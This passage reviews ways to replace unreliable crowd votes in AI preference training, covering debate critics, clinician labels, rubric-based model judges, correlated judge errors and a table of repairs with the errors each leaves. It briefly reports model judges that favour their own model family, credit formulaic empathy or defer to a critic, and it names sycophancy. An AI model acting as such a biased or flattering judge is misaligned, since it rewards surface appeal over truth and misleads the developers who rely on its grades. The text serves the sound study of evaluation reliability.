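When votes are unreliable enough, a developer may do better without them. Outcomes are the best substitute when they are available. For example, a program can test code for known security flaws. But the outcome of a decision about a relationship may take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

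Known outcomes can also show how far to trust a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong language model answer programming problems or logic puzzles and a weaker one judge whether each answer was correct. Tests or hidden solutions provided the true result. The strong model argued for its own answer, either alone or with a critic that was free to agree or disagree.

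The critic improved the judge's labels in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked answers much less often when it had a critic, treating the critic's assessment as evidence.

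This suggests that a critic helps with a shared error only if it has information the judge lacks. A critic with the same misconception would miss the error too. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to subjects where no program can check the answer, such as most financial and personal advice.

Expert labels add knowledge that voters lack, but experts differ too. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which describes a set of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, notes that some clinicians may apply stricter standards than others. The team added an offset and a slope for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model, and limited their size so that the adjustment would not remove real disagreement. This makes strict and lenient clinicians easier to compare, but it can't show which of them is right or correct an error that the whole profession makes.

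Experts are also expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model judge by written principles. In one encouraging case on emotional support, Chi and colleagues gave two models a rubric of nine behaviours, such as agreeing with the user's moral judgment of others. Both models' ratings agreed substantially with those of clinically trained raters, while lay raters' agreement with the trained raters was poor on endorsement.

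Other tests of such judges are less reassuring. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge and two experts decided whether the counsellor in each of 100 dialogues had done harm. They agreed 78% to 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. When most dialogues are harmful, a judge that labels nearly all of them harmful will often match the experts, even if it can't distinguish harmful dialogues from harmless ones.

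*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) found that an overly lenient model judge sometimes gave credit for superficial or formulaic empathy. A developer who replaced votes with this judge could still reward the same warm phrases that voters like. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found a different bias in one of the three judges it tested, which scored replies from its own model family 0.99 points higher.

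Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, even when they are very capable. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the same preference pairs from RewardBench. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. On a dataset of safety judgments, the three averaged only 71% accuracy, and their errors were just as strongly correlated.

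Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so greater independence is useful only if the added judges are accurate enough.

These shared errors can lean consistently toward one answer, as a crowd's can. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges classified how two statements were related. "Contradiction" was the right answer for 16.5% of the items, but it made up 51% of the wrong answers on items that all nine judges got wrong.

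Clearer instructions don't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the other judges repeated the confident errors of Jev, a cheaper model made for this sort of grading. Jev's maker warns that it may read negations and limits on scope too literally. The researchers had told the other judges, all ordinary language models, to pay attention to both, but the errors still occurred. Human raters disagreed on some of the items, so not every mismatch was a clear mistake by the judges.

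A model judge may also have learned the crowd's misconception from its training on human text and votes. The questions used to test it, like those for human annotators, should therefore include some where the popular answer is known to be wrong, such as a coding question whose most popular answer works but accepts any certificate.

| Repair | Data needed | Error removed | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
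| Keep only large vote margins | Vote totals | Most random error | Shared error, perhaps in a larger proportion |
| Keep only large reward differences | Labels and a first reward model | Unclear preferences | Mistakes that the labels favour consistently |
| Adjust for position and earlier votes | The order of votes and answers' positions | Effects of exposure and herding | False beliefs |
| Remove a preference for length or tone | Examples that differ only in style | Rewards for style | False beliefs and most sycophancy |
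| Relabel a harmful pattern | A way to find the pairs and a trusted label for them | The chosen pattern | Mistakes nobody looked for |
| Add constructed pairs | Knowledge of the mistake and the right answer | Mistakes built into the pairs | Other mistakes, including any in the popular answers used |
| Subtract a penalty from the reward | A reliable detector of the mistake | Growth of the mistake during training | The starting model's own mistakes |
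| Use outcomes | A result that someone can measure | Mistakes that the result reveals | Harm that is delayed, unmeasured or lost in noise |
| Use expert labels | Qualified people and the relevant facts | Many lay misconceptions | Experts' shared errors and gaps in the facts |
| Use model judges with written principles | A rubric and trusted test cases | Careless votes and some lay misconceptions | Errors that the judges share |
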